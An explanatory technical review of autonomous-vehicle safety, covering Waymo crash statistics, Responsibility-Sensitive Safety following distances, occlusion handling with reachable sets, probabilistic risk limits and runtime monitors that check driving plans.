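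Another objection is that robotaxis often travel empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 28 percent of crashes involving driverless vehicles injured somebody, compared with 66 percent for human-driven vehicles. The share rose to 44 percent for driverless vehicles with a passenger, so empty vehicles accounted for about 42 percent of the gap in severity. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anybody is inside. The airbag rate fell by about as much as the injury rate, so empty cars cannot explain most of the reduction in crashes per mile.

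Comparisons with human drivers also include drunk drivers and older cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study that tested the effect of older cars, using insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Claims for bodily injury were 92 percent lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90 percent lower than for the newest ones, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

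Drink and distraction are harder to account for, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. Teoh and colleagues also caution that beating an average that includes impaired drivers does not make a vehicle "safe". Before release, Waymo compares its system in collision-avoidance tests with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. This model is closer than the average driver to the British standard of a careful and competent driver, but the tests do not measure a crash rate.

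Crash data from Teoh and colleagues give no sign that Waymo's cars attract rear-end collisions, although some critics suspect that robotaxis brake unpredictably and cause others to hit them. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 percent less often than they did with human drivers, but this figure rests on only 13 crashes and could be due to chance. Waymo's cars also ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. This is weaker evidence, because a driver who follows too closely may still be reacting to a needless stop.

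The record covers only Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that competitors do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Jang avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all operators. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes while turning across another vehicle's path made up a smaller share of driverless vehicles' crashes. But the mix cannot show whether a company's vehicles crash more often than human drivers.

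### Why a good average can hide a rare danger

Suppose a triggering condition, such as low sun behind a signal, is present in one of every thousand miles, and the car has 20 times the human rate of injury crashes in those miles. Waymo's average would rise from 0.67 to about 0.75 injury crashes per million miles, which would still be 80 percent below the human benchmark.

Sorting the crashes by condition would reveal this problem. In 271.3 million miles, the car would have driven about 271,000 miles in low sun and had about 20 injury crashes in those miles. But this works only if somebody recorded the condition, and good results are less informative than bad ones. If the car had no injury crashes in those 271,000 miles, the upper bound on its injury crash rate would still be 11 per million miles, about three times the average human rate.

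Published data are thin even for ordinary conditions. Only 2 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the study by Teoh and colleagues happened on a wet road, and the study had no figures for how far the cars had driven in the wet. Waymo's benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, and its five areas have no appreciable snow. Teoh and colleagues counted only three crashes with cyclists. The resulting rate was 19 percent above that of human drivers, but the plausible range ran from 62 percent below the human rate to more than three times that rate. Waymo's later data, with over five times the mileage, show a large reduction in cyclist injuries.

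More driving solved that problem because cyclists are common. But Waymo's whole record includes only about 2,700 miles in a condition that is present in one mile out of 100,000. A car with 20 times the human injury-crash rate in that condition would have had an 82 percent chance of no injury crashes over those miles. To find the fault, the developer would have to know that the condition mattered and then run thousands of deliberate tests in it.

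## Keeping a safe distance when measurements are wrong and traffic is hidden

Engineers can learn little from crash records about conditions the fleet has rarely driven in. For some dangers, they can calculate how much room a car needs and prove that it will not hit anything while it keeps that room. The proof doesn't require miles of driving, but it depends on accurate measurements and assumptions about what other people will do.

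### The following distance of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known calculation of this kind is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. No car can rule out every crash, because a car with traffic on all sides cannot stop other vehicles from driving into it. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes a crash, provided other road users stay within stated limits.

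One of its rules is not to hit anyone from behind. Suppose the car in front brakes as hard as it can. For a response time ρ, the car behind has not yet reacted, and in the worst case it is still accelerating at a rate a. If its speed was v, it covers vρ + ½aρ² in that time and reaches a speed of v + aρ. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, which takes another (v + aρ)² / 2b. Meanwhile the lead car, with speed u and braking rate B, needs u² / 2B to stop. The safe distance is what the rear car travels minus what the lead car travels, or zero if that is negative:

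d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and may then brake at only 4 m/s², while the lead car may brake at 8 m/s². The rear car travels 10.25 metres before it brakes and 55.1 metres while braking. The lead car stops in 25 metres, so the gap must be about 40.4 metres, or two seconds of driving at the initial speed. Most of that gap is needed because the rear car may brake only half as hard as the lead car. If both braked at 8 m/s², 12.8 metres would be enough.

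The formula compares only the two cars' stopping positions. This is enough when the rear car has the weaker brakes, because once the two speeds are equal, the gap can only shrink until both cars are at rest. RSS also requires the rear car to start braking within ρ of the gap becoming unsafe and to continue until the gap is safe again. A car that always does this never hits the car in front, as long as the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this for straight-line driving using KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems.

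The formula can fail if the rear car has better brakes. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the cars can then collide before they stop, even though the rear car's calculated stopping point is behind the lead car's. If the braking rates in the example are reversed, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the lead car at 4, the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the rear car gains 0.75 metres before it starts braking and another 1.1 metres before the speeds match, so it needs a gap of at least 1.9 metres. Koopman and colleagues added a term to the formula for such cases.

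### Allowing for wrong measurements

The car's measurements of the speeds and the gap are inexact. If the errors have known limits, the car can put the least favourable values into the formula. For example, if the largest possible errors are 0.2 m/s in its own speed, 1 m/s in the lead car's speed and 0.5 metres in the gap, it can add 0.2 m/s to its own measured speed, subtract 1 m/s from the lead car's and subtract 0.5 metres from the gap.

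| | As measured | Least favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Own speed | 20 m/s | 20.2 m/s |
| Lead car's speed | 20 m/s | 19 m/s |
| Distance before braking | 10.25 m | 10.35 m |
| Own braking distance | 55.1 m | 56.2 m |
| Lead car's braking distance | 25.0 m | 22.6 m |
| Allowance for range error | none | 0.5 m |
| Gap required | 40.4 m | 44.5 m |

The errors add about 4.1 metres to the gap, and the error in the lead car's speed accounts for 2.4 metres of that. A better speed measurement would therefore shorten the gap more than a better range measurement.

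The limits themselves are uncertain, however. If errors in the lead car's measured speed follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, about 2.3 percent of readings will overstate the speed by more than 1 m/s. Averaging several readings helps, but Koopman and colleagues point out that a run of bad readings is always possible, so a proof based on sensor data is never quite complete. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) shows that a controller designed to keep a system inside a set of safe states still does so if measurement errors are small enough. If the errors are somewhat larger, the guarantee covers only an enlarged set, so the car might get closer to the one ahead than its designers intended.

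Physical conditions can matter more than sensor error. A 5 percent downhill gradient reduces both cars' braking by about 0.5 m/s² and raises the safe distance from 40.4 metres to about 46.5, a bigger change than all three measurement errors together. Koopman and colleagues also list hot or wet brakes, worn tyres and bends, where the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a robot that must stay 1.90 metres from people. With 60 milliseconds more reaction time, weaker brakes and 10 centimetres more sensing error, it needs 2.86 metres. If its software still checks against 1.90 metres, it will accept gaps that are too short.

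*VLM-CASE* (2026) adjusts the RSS distance while the car drives. It ties the assumed braking to the road surface and adds a margin for poor visibility:

margin = (d₀ + τv)(1 − o)^α

Here o runs from 0, when the car can see nothing ahead, to 1 for a perfect view, and d₀, τ and α are constants. With invented values of d₀ = 2 metres, τ = 0.5 seconds and α = 1, a car at 20 m/s with o = 0.75 would add 3 metres. Adjusting the margin this way is better than using one fixed margin for all weather, but it requires the car to judge correctly how well it can see.

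### The assumptions developers have to choose

The 8 m/s² for the lead car is an assumption. How hard that car can actually brake depends on its tyres, any brake upgrades and the driver's leg strength, as Koopman and colleagues note, and the car behind cannot measure these in advance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set such values, because a high value slows traffic, while a low one means the proof does not cover some real cases.

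A few rules do set such values. A presentation by the working group for the IEEE 2846 standard (2022) cites a German regulation that lets an automated vehicle assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². In the example, this assumption would increase the gap from 40.4 to 45.4 metres.

IEEE 2846 sets out, for common traffic situations, which kinds of assumption a developer has to consider when building a safety model. The developer supplies the numbers. The working group's presentation gives these samples:

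| Situation | What the developer has to limit |
|---|---|
| Following another road user | How hard it may brake |
| Being followed | How fast the follower may accelerate, how weakly it may brake and how late it may respond |
| A pedestrian or cyclist crossing | Speed, change of direction and response time |
| A junction with hidden road users | Braking, change of direction, and acceleration forwards and sideways |

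The limits should cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which the standard defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". People can disagree about which limits meet this definition. The group's review of research found top speeds for pedestrians of 1.8 m/s when walking and 4.0 m/s when jogging in laboratory tests, 4.6 m/s for people crossing a road illegally, and 12.4 m/s for a runner, which is about the peak speed of a world-record sprinter. Assuming a maximum of 1.8 m/s would underestimate a child chasing a ball, but assuming 12.4 m/s would leave the car hardly able to move in a shopping street.

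IEEE (2024) has since published a recommended practice, IEEE 3321, on how to choose these values, update them as a situation develops and check them against the model's results. It also approved an amendment to the standard itself in 2025, according to IEEE's list of the group's work. The working group warns on its page, *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, that following the recommended practice does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A written assumption is still useful in a safety case because a reviewer can compare it with recorded traffic.

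### Stopping within the visible distance

Hidden road users have already been involved in crashes with driverless cars. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes three that Waymo reported to NHTSA. In San Francisco, a city bus hid a passenger car in October 2023, and a delivery truck hid a cyclist in February 2024. In Phoenix, an SUV hid a turning vehicle in April 2024. The injuries were minor, and the reports do not assign blame.

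The simplest protection is to drive slowly enough to stop within the stretch of road the car can observe. If that stretch is D metres long, the distance covered during the response plus the braking distance must not exceed it:

vρ + v² / 2b ≤ D

Solving for the highest speed gives:

v = −bρ + √(b²ρ² + 2bD)

With 15 metres of visible road, a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², bρ is 3 and 2bD is 180. The limit is √189 − 3, or about 10.7 m/s (39 km/h). If a wet road reduces braking to 3 m/s², the limit falls to 8.1 m/s.

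This protects a stationary obstacle, such as a broken-down car beyond a bend. It is not enough for a hidden oncoming vehicle, which also travels part of the 15 metres, or for a person who steps out from behind a van 5 metres ahead. In these cases, the car also has to work out how far a hidden road user could move.

### Reachable sets

A reachable set contains every place another road user could reach within a given time. Suppose a car 30 metres ahead is travelling away at 10 m/s, and it can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and brake at up to 8 m/s². After one second it will be between 36 and 41.5 metres from the measuring car's original position. After two seconds the range is 36.25 to 56 metres, because the car may have stopped or may have kept accelerating. If the planned path avoids the whole range at each moment, it avoids the other car whatever its driver decides.

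For hidden road users, the calculation starts from every position and speed they could have. Nyberg and colleagues use it in a planner that works roughly as follows:

1. Work out which parts of the road the sensors cover.
2. Start each visible road user at the measured position and speed. Fill the hidden parts with possible road users, at every speed up to an assumed maximum.
3. Move all of them forward in time, allowing every acceleration within the assumed limits and the traffic rules.
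4. Generate many possible paths for the car. Keep those that avoid collisions if visible traffic behaves as predicted and nobody emerges.
5. For each of these, check that the car could still brake to a stop without touching any reachable set.
6. Choose the best remaining path. If there is none, carry out the emergency stop that the previous round of calculation found to be safe.

The last step makes the guarantee continue from one moment to the next, because the car never starts a movement unless it already has a safe way to end it.

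Nyberg and colleagues tested this in a simulation of a car approaching a crest on a single lane. The car started at 14 m/s, had a target speed of 15 m/s, could brake at up to 5 m/s² and replanned every 0.2 seconds. Its view shrank from 50 metres to 15 as it neared the crest. At 15 m/s it would need 25.5 metres to stop, so by the stopping formula it had to slow to about 11.3 m/s to be able to stop within the 15 metres it could see. The researchers assumed that other vehicles would not exceed 20 m/s or brake harder than 8 m/s².

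They compared three planners, with and without a stationary vehicle behind the crest. A planner that considered only visible traffic kept its speed and could not stop in time. When they added a check for hidden vehicles that could override this planner, the car stopped. However, the check did nothing for about two seconds and then triggered emergency braking, even when the road beyond was empty. On the empty road, the car then accelerated sharply until the check intervened again. The new planner slowed down early and needed no emergency braking in either case.

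So the override was safe for the car that used it but would have been unpleasant for a driver close behind. The experiment was small, with one lane and no pedestrians, and the car had perfect detection of everything in view. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) had already applied reachable sets to three junctions where parked and moving obstacles blocked the view. Its planner avoided every collision and still got through the traffic.

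### Does full caution stop traffic?

A car that allows for everything a hidden person might do may not be able to drive at all. For example, a person may step out from behind a parked van whose edge is 2 metres from the car's path, and the car can detect them only as they pass that edge. Someone walking at 1.8 m/s reaches the path in 1.1 seconds. With the same response time and braking as before, the car can always either stop or get past first if it drives at no more than about 7.3 m/s (26 km/h). A jogger at 4 m/s reaches the path in half a second, which is the car's whole response time, so no speed above zero rules out contact.

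Following distances have the same problem. If a car must allow for the car in front stopping instantly, its safe distance at 20 m/s grows from 40.4 to 65.4 metres. With cars 5 metres long, a lane could then carry about 1,020 cars an hour instead of 1,590. Other drivers would also move into the gap, and the car would have to slow down again to restore it. In a similar motorway example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a car at 30 m/s must stay 45 metres back, even with strong brakes, to allow for a stopped vehicle hidden by the car ahead, and drivers commonly leave much less.

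An RSS car does not have to guard against unreasonable behaviour by other road users. It may assume that a hidden vehicle is not exceeding some speed limit, that the car in front has kept a safe distance from whatever is ahead of it, and that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car will not step out. These assumptions let traffic flow and resemble how courts judge human drivers. But the assumption about pedestrians removes much of the danger from the analysis without making a child behind a parked van any safer. Outside a school, a developer should choose a more cautious assumption.

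There are other ways to reduce caution without assuming there is no danger. One is for the car to use what it has already observed. If a bus hides 20 metres of a lane, and nothing has entered or left that stretch for two seconds, then any vehicle still inside has averaged less than 10 m/s, so the planner can remove faster vehicles from the reachable set. The car can also move sideways in its lane or creep forward for a better view. Sensors mounted at the junction could cover the hidden area too, although few streets have them. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) calls them an underexplored complement to sensors on the vehicle.

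Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small ones, such as "flat and dry" or "icy hill", each with its own strict limits, so that a car on a dry road does not have to keep the distance that ice requires. The car may still be wrong about which small domain it is in, but engineers can estimate that error separately, and the proof within each domain still holds.

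These replies answer much of the objection for following distances and blind junctions, but less of it for a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. There, the jogger could always appear and the car's sensors can detect little, so the choice is between driving very slowly and accepting some risk.

### Limiting the probability instead

*Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) requires the probability of staying safe over a chosen period to remain above 1 − ε, where ε is a small risk that the designer explicitly accepts.

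The method estimates this probability by simulating many approaches to a blind junction. In each run the car drives normally until a pedestrian comes into view and then brakes hard, and the estimate is the share of runs without a collision. While driving, the car may choose only actions that do not use up its safety surplus too fast. Suppose the limit is 99 percent, the current estimate is 99.5 percent and the designer allows the car to use a tenth of the surplus per second. The probability may then fall by at most 0.05 percentage points per second. If it drops below 99 percent, the car must raise it, usually by slowing down. In the CARLA driving simulator, the method balanced safety and progress better than several existing methods.

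An ε that seems tolerable can be far too high for a fleet. If 3,000 robotaxis each pass 500 parked vans a day and the risk of a collision is 1 in 100,000 per van, the fleet will average 15 collisions a day. To average one a year, the risk would have to be about 1 in 550 million per van. To show this by simulation alone, developers would need about 1.6 billion runs without a collision, and the simulated pedestrians would have to step out as often as real ones do.

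Learned predictions depend on data in the same way. *Don't double it* (2026) describes methods that divide a hidden area into a grid and predict how likely each cell is to contain somebody. Many of these methods mark the same possible person in several cells, so the planner avoids more paths than necessary. The paper's own model reduces these duplicates.

In *FloCOS*, Dong, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the region that each visible vehicle will occupy. If the region is too small, the planner may steer into space that the other vehicle is about to use, and if it is too large, it blocks a usable gap. They used 197,464 short recordings from a public Waymo dataset. From one second of movement, the model predicts the next two seconds as a combination of eight shapes, so it can cover both a left turn and a straight path without also blocking the road between them. In 1,000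 test scenarios, the regions were compact and usually covered the true positions, and a planner using them completed more manoeuvres than with the rival methods.

That gain in efficiency is useful, but the regions do not give a bound like the one in the crest experiment. Even if they had covered every vehicle in all 1,000 scenarios, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. A reachable set, by contrast, covers rare behaviour by construction, provided its limits are right.

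Planners also tend to get probabilities wrong. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) cites several studies in which collisions were much rarer than the planner's limit allowed, so the vehicle had been needlessly cautious. An overconfident planner has the opposite problem and collides more often than its limit allows. Worse data can also make a situation look safer, which is called probability dilution. Suppose a pedestrian is equally likely to be anywhere in a strip 4 metres wide that includes the car's 2-metre path. The chance that the pedestrian is in the path is 50 percent. If fog widens the strip to 40 metres, the chance falls to 5 percent, and a car with a 10 percent limit drives on.

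It therefore seems sensible to use hard bounds wherever the car can still drive under them, and to use probabilities only for the remaining risks, with a low speed to limit the harm. Combining the two also lets a reviewer see which risks the developer has excluded and which it has accepted.

### When the guarantee fails

All of these calculations start from a list of detected objects, so a larger error allowance doesn't help when the perception system misses a stopped car. For this reason, *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) treats failed detections separately from measurement errors and uses the probability of detecting a hazard at each distance.

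When perception misses an object, the planner can also lose its protection against hidden ones. If the sensors cover a patch of road and perception reports it empty, the planner deletes the hypothetical pedestrians it had placed there. If perception has missed a real pedestrian in that patch, the planner no longer allows for one. Nyberg and colleagues suggest treating the edge of the visible area as hidden, to allow for imperfect perception. This would help near the edge, but not with a person in the middle of the view. Finding missed objects is a task for monitors that check perception, while other monitors enforce the safe distance.

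Late detection is less serious, but even a short delay greatly increases the impact speed. The car that could just stop within 15 metres from 10.7 m/s will hit an obstacle at about 6 m/s if it detects the obstacle 12 metres away, and at 7.7 m/s if it detects it 10 metres away. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) therefore treats detection distance as a continuous quantity. A pass mark at 15 metres would count both cases as total failures, although braking removes much of the car's energy before impact.

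The guarantee also fails when somebody breaks an assumption. If the lead car in the first example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the 40.4-metre gap is 5 metres too short, and a following car that brakes at only 4 m/s² hits it at 6.3 m/s. Some violations leave no useful margin. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* describes a July 2026 collision in Los Angeles in which a car hit a pedestrian, crossed the double yellow lines and ran into the front of a Waymo car. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report of another collision there in September, in which a speeding SUV crossed three lanes towards a robotaxi that had begun to slow. RSS has a separate safe distance for oncoming traffic, but it assumes that the driver on the wrong side also brakes, and the SUV kept going.

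## Monitors that check driving decisions

A safe-distance formula helps only if the car follows it. The planner that chooses the car's path may be a neural network, and it is usually too complex for engineers to prove that it always follows the formula. Engineers can instead add a runtime monitor, a much smaller program that checks each plan before the car carries it out.

### A planner that proposes and a monitor that checks

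The usual arrangement is called Simplex. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes it as a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller for dangerous situations, and a monitor that selects which one is in control. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777. The main controller is highly optimised, while a secondary one uses the control laws of the older 747 to keep the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

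In a car, the loop might run ten times a second:

1. The planner proposes a path for the next few seconds. It also supplies a fail-safe path, which branches off at the next check and usually ends in a stop.
2. The monitor takes the car's own speed and the estimated positions and speeds of other road users, and calculates their reachable sets.
3. It tests a condition, such as whether the fail-safe path avoids all of those sets.
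4. If the condition holds, the car follows the proposed path until the next check, and the monitor stores the new fail-safe path.
5. If the condition fails, the monitor corrects the plan or rejects it. If no acceptable plan is available, the car follows the fail-safe path that the monitor stored last time.
6. The monitor has a deadline, perhaps 20 of the 100 milliseconds. If it gives no verdict by then, the car treats the plan as rejected.

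*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) pairs each proposed path with a fail-safe path, and its monitor checks the fail-safe path against worst-case movements by other traffic. The proposed path can then rely on ordinary predictions, because the car can still leave it if those predictions turn out wrong. The stored path comes from *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* and serves the same purpose as the stored emergency stop in the crest experiment.

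Some systems do not require braking to pass a full check. *AutoAgent0* (2026) fully checks a recovery path before the car starts it and applies simpler checks during the manoeuvre. If no path passes the full check, the car brakes. Braking is probably the best option left, but it cannot count as a verified manoeuvre in a safety case.

A monitor can also check the effects of a command beyond the next few seconds. The monitor in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) rejects a command that is safe for now but would take the car into a restricted area or make the rest of the trip impossible. The car then stays in its lane and slows down.

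How often the monitor takes over depends on how much engineers have proved about the safe controller. They define a recovery region, the set of states from which that controller can always keep the car safe, and the monitor switches to the controller at the region's boundary. For example, a car approaching a stopped lorry at 15 m/s needs 22.5 metres to stop if the proof covers braking at 5 m/s². If the proof covers only 3 m/s², the monitor has to switch at 37.5 metres, even on a dry road where the car could brake much harder.

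*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem for mobile robots by using several safe controllers and calculating the safe region for the current conditions. This kept the system safe when the researchers injected faults and when the main controller had learned by imitation.

### How a rule becomes a number

Signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time, assigns each rule a margin, which is positive when the rule holds and negative when the car breaks it. If the speed limit is 90 km/h and the planned speed peaks at 85 km/h, the margin is 5 km/h. A monitor can use a shrinking margin to warn that the car is about to break a rule, which it can't do with only a pass or fail result.

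If two rules must both hold, their combined margin is the smaller of the two margins. If either rule is enough, it is the larger. If a rule must hold throughout a period, its margin is the lowest value in that period. For example, if a car must keep a gap of at least 40 metres and its plan gives gaps of 44, 42 and 41 metres over the next three seconds, the plan's margin is 1 metre.

Taking the smallest margin across several rules can mislead when the rules use different units. If a car is 2 metres from a pedestrian and 1 m/s below the speed limit, the speed margin is the smaller number, although the distance to the pedestrian is much more worrying. Developers therefore have to scale the margins to make them comparable.

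### What to do when the answer is unknown

Suppose the required gap is 40 metres and the car measures 42, with an error of up to 3 metres. The true gap is between 39 and 45 metres, so the margin is between −1 and +5 metres. The rule may or may not hold, so the correct verdict is "unknown". A reading of 44 metres would make the verdict "true", and one of 36 would make it "false". With a better sensor, whose error is at most 1 metre, a reading of 42 would also give "true".

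*Online Monitoring of Spatio-Temporal Properties for Imprecise Signals* (2021) calculates margins as ranges like this. The method also works when a reading is missing, where an ordinary monitor would need an estimated value. *RobTL* (2022) applies the same idea to simulation, giving the verdict "unknown" if the pass mark lies inside the confidence interval of the result.

A monitor can sometimes reach a definite verdict even when it can't tell whether one part of a rule is met. *Property-Directed Verified Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2020) treats "unknown and false" as false and "unknown or true" as true. For example, if a rule requires a car to stay within the speed limit and keep a safe gap, a speeding car breaks the rule even if the gap is unknown.

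The designer has to decide what the car does when the verdict stays unknown. If the car treats an unknown verdict as a violation, it must measure a gap of at least 43 metres. A true gap of 46 metres can produce that reading, so the car may have to stay 6 metres further back than the rule requires. If the car treats an unknown verdict as a pass, it carries on at any reading of 37 metres or more, even though the true gap could be only 34 metres.

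A middle course is to stop accelerating, take more measurements, and brake if the monitor's verdict is still unknown after half a second. This suits a gap that is at worst a metre too short, but it would be a poor response to a pedestrian who may be in the lane 10 metres ahead.

A verdict can also be unknown because the event is not over. One formal version of Chinese traffic law requires a car within 2 metres of the stop line at a red light to slow to below 0.5 m/s within three seconds, unless it is turning right. After one second, a car still moving at 2 m/s has neither kept nor broken the rule. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) defines the verdict as "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the rule, "false" if every continuation breaks it, and "unknown" otherwise. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) adds upper and lower bounds on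 the final margin. Once the upper bound falls to zero, the car can no longer achieve a positive margin.

Waiting resolves this uncertainty but may not correct for a biased sensor, so a monitor should record why a verdict is unknown. Monitors can never reach a verdict on some rules. For example, no finite drive can prove or disprove that a car will always return to the right-hand lane eventually. Ferrando and Cardoso design monitors that shut down when they detect that they can no longer reach a verdict, which frees computing power. For a car, it is usually better to put a deadline in the rule.

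### Acting while a safe action still exists

A safety rule can still have a positive margin when it is too late to avoid breaking it. If a car is travelling at 15 m/s and a stopped lorry is 10 metres ahead, the rule "do not touch the lorry" has a margin of 10 metres, but the car needs 22.5 metres to stop. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, point out that ordinary software can stop when it detects an error, but a car cannot go back in time and try something else.

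The monitor therefore has to check a stricter condition, one that leaves the car a way out. Engineers look for an invariant set, a collection of safe states in which the car always has at least one action that keeps it inside the set. For the stopped lorry, and with braking at b, the set contains every distance x and speed v for which

x ≥ v² / 2b

Suppose the monitor checks every tenth of a second and the car is travelling at 15 m/s, 24.5 metres from the lorry. If the car keeps its speed, it will be 23 metres away at the next check, which still leaves enough room to stop. At 23 metres it has to brake immediately, because another tenth of a second at that speed would leave 21.5 metres, which is too little. It stops half a metre short of the lorry. If the monitor checked only five times a second, the car would have to brake at 24.5 metres, so a slower monitor makes the car brake farther from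 the lorry.

*SanDRA* (2025) checks driving decisions made by a language model and keeps a fail-safe solution ready at all times. On a motorway, that solution can end with the car following traffic under a cruise control that has been proved correct, which is much safer than stopping in the lane.

In *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) present a method that enforces a rule only if every permitted state has an action that leads to another permitted state. They tested it on a simulated cruise control that issued dangerous commands. The car started 95 metres behind another car, which drove at a constant 50 km/h, and had to stay more than 10 metres away. Without the monitor, it came too close. The monitor delayed one acceleration command by 0.29 seconds and blocked another. It also inserted a command to hold the speed and a later one to slow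 down, both between the controller's one-second steps. The car then kept the required distance. The monitor took an average of 4.67 milliseconds per command.

This was a single run with exact measurements. The monitor was stricter than necessary, blocking acceleration at a gap of 79 metres with the car travelling at about 19 m/s. Sarwar and colleagues' formula gives a maximum safe speed of 32 m/s at that distance. The extra caution came from dividing the road into a few zones with fixed permissions, which keeps the monitor simple but leaves some of the available distance unused.

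Invariant sets can take a long time to compute, but engineers can do most of the computation in advance. In *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance*, Nenchev and Sotiriadis (2026) needed 55 minutes to compute a single set for a robot's whole task of patrolling two areas. When they used one set per area and checked both, the computation took about six seconds, and each check during the patrol took 0.03 milliseconds instead of 1 millisecond.

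If a monitor raises alerts but does not replace commands, its safe sets must hold for every command the robot could choose. Near other traffic, a car would hardly ever be in such a set, since one possible command is full acceleration towards the vehicle in front. A monitor that can overrule the planner needs only one safe command, so it can permit far more.

### Checking the assumptions behind a proof

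An invariant set depends on assumptions about other road users, and a monitor can test some of these assumptions. In *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016) proved that a simulated service robot would never drive into an obstacle as long as no obstacle moved faster than 0.2 m/s. While the robot drove, a monitor compared the obstacles' actual speeds with this limit, and the robot braked when the monitor detected a faster obstacle.

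The monitor made the robot safe in some conditions that the proof did not cover. It did not prevent every collision, because some obstacles moved too fast for the robot to stop in time. The robot also collided with obstacles that stayed within the limit when the distance at which it reacted was too short.

The same method could help with following distance. In the earlier example, the rear car braked at 4 m/s² and hit a lead car that braked at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8. But 4 m/s² was only the braking the rear car could count on. If it detects at once that the assumption has been violated and brakes at about 4.4 m/s², it avoids the collision. Most dry roads allow much harder braking than that.

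An assumption monitor detects a violation only after it has begun, so it is most useful when the car still has a safety margin. It does not help if a hidden runner appears 3 metres ahead. The planner can still use a violation to adjust its later assumptions. For example, if one vehicle on a street is driving well above the assumed top speed, the planner can assume higher speeds for hidden vehicles on the rest of that street.

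### Verified monitors when the true state is hidden

A monitor can contain errors, or test a condition that does not imply safety. Mitsch and Platzer address both problems by deriving the monitor from a proof. Engineers first model the controller's permitted choices, the vehicle's physics and each sensor's error. They then use KeYmaera X, the proof-checking program also used on the following-distance rule, to prove that every run of the model is safe. The software turns the model into a formula that compares successive readings. The proof applies to the real car as long as the model could have produced those readings. Otherwise, a fallback controller takes over.

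The difficulty is that the monitor never has the true values. Suppose each reading ŷ is within Δ of the true value y. The monitor then tests whether

- some value y within Δ of the last reading
- could lead, under the model, to some value y⁺ within Δ of the new reading.

This test shows only that at least one possible value would justify the controller's action, and the true value may be a different one. The controller therefore has to choose actions that are safe for every value within Δ of its reading, and engineers prove in advance that it does.

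Comparing only two readings at a time can miss violations of the model's assumptions. Suppose the model assumes the car ahead keeps a constant speed, and each speed reading may be wrong by up to 1 m/s. Two readings can then differ by up to 2 m/s even if the speed hasn't changed.

| Reading (m/s) | Change since last reading | Speeds this reading allows | Speeds all readings allow |
|---|---|---|---|
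| 20.0 | – | 19.0 to 21.0 | 19.0 to 21.0 |
| 21.5 | 1.5 | 20.5 to 22.5 | 20.5 to 21.0 |
| 23.0 | 1.5 | 22.0 to 24.0 | none |

Neither change exceeds 2 m/s, so a monitor that compares neighbouring readings raises no alarm, even though no constant speed fits all three readings. Mitsch and Platzer show that such a monitor can accept a drift of up to 2Δ(n + 1) beyond what the model predicts over n steps. In this example, the drift can reach 22 m/s after ten steps, which is more than the car's speed and may take only a second.

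They therefore add a rolling check, which carries forward the range in the last column and narrows it with each reading. The check stores only two numbers, the lower and upper bound, and raises an alarm at the third reading. In real traffic, the model would also have to account for the lead car speeding up and slowing down, which widens the range again and makes a slow drift harder to detect.

The method also covers actuators that do not follow the controller's commands exactly, for instance when a wheel slips. The monitor cannot measure the true braking force, but it can test whether some force within the permitted error explains the change in speed.

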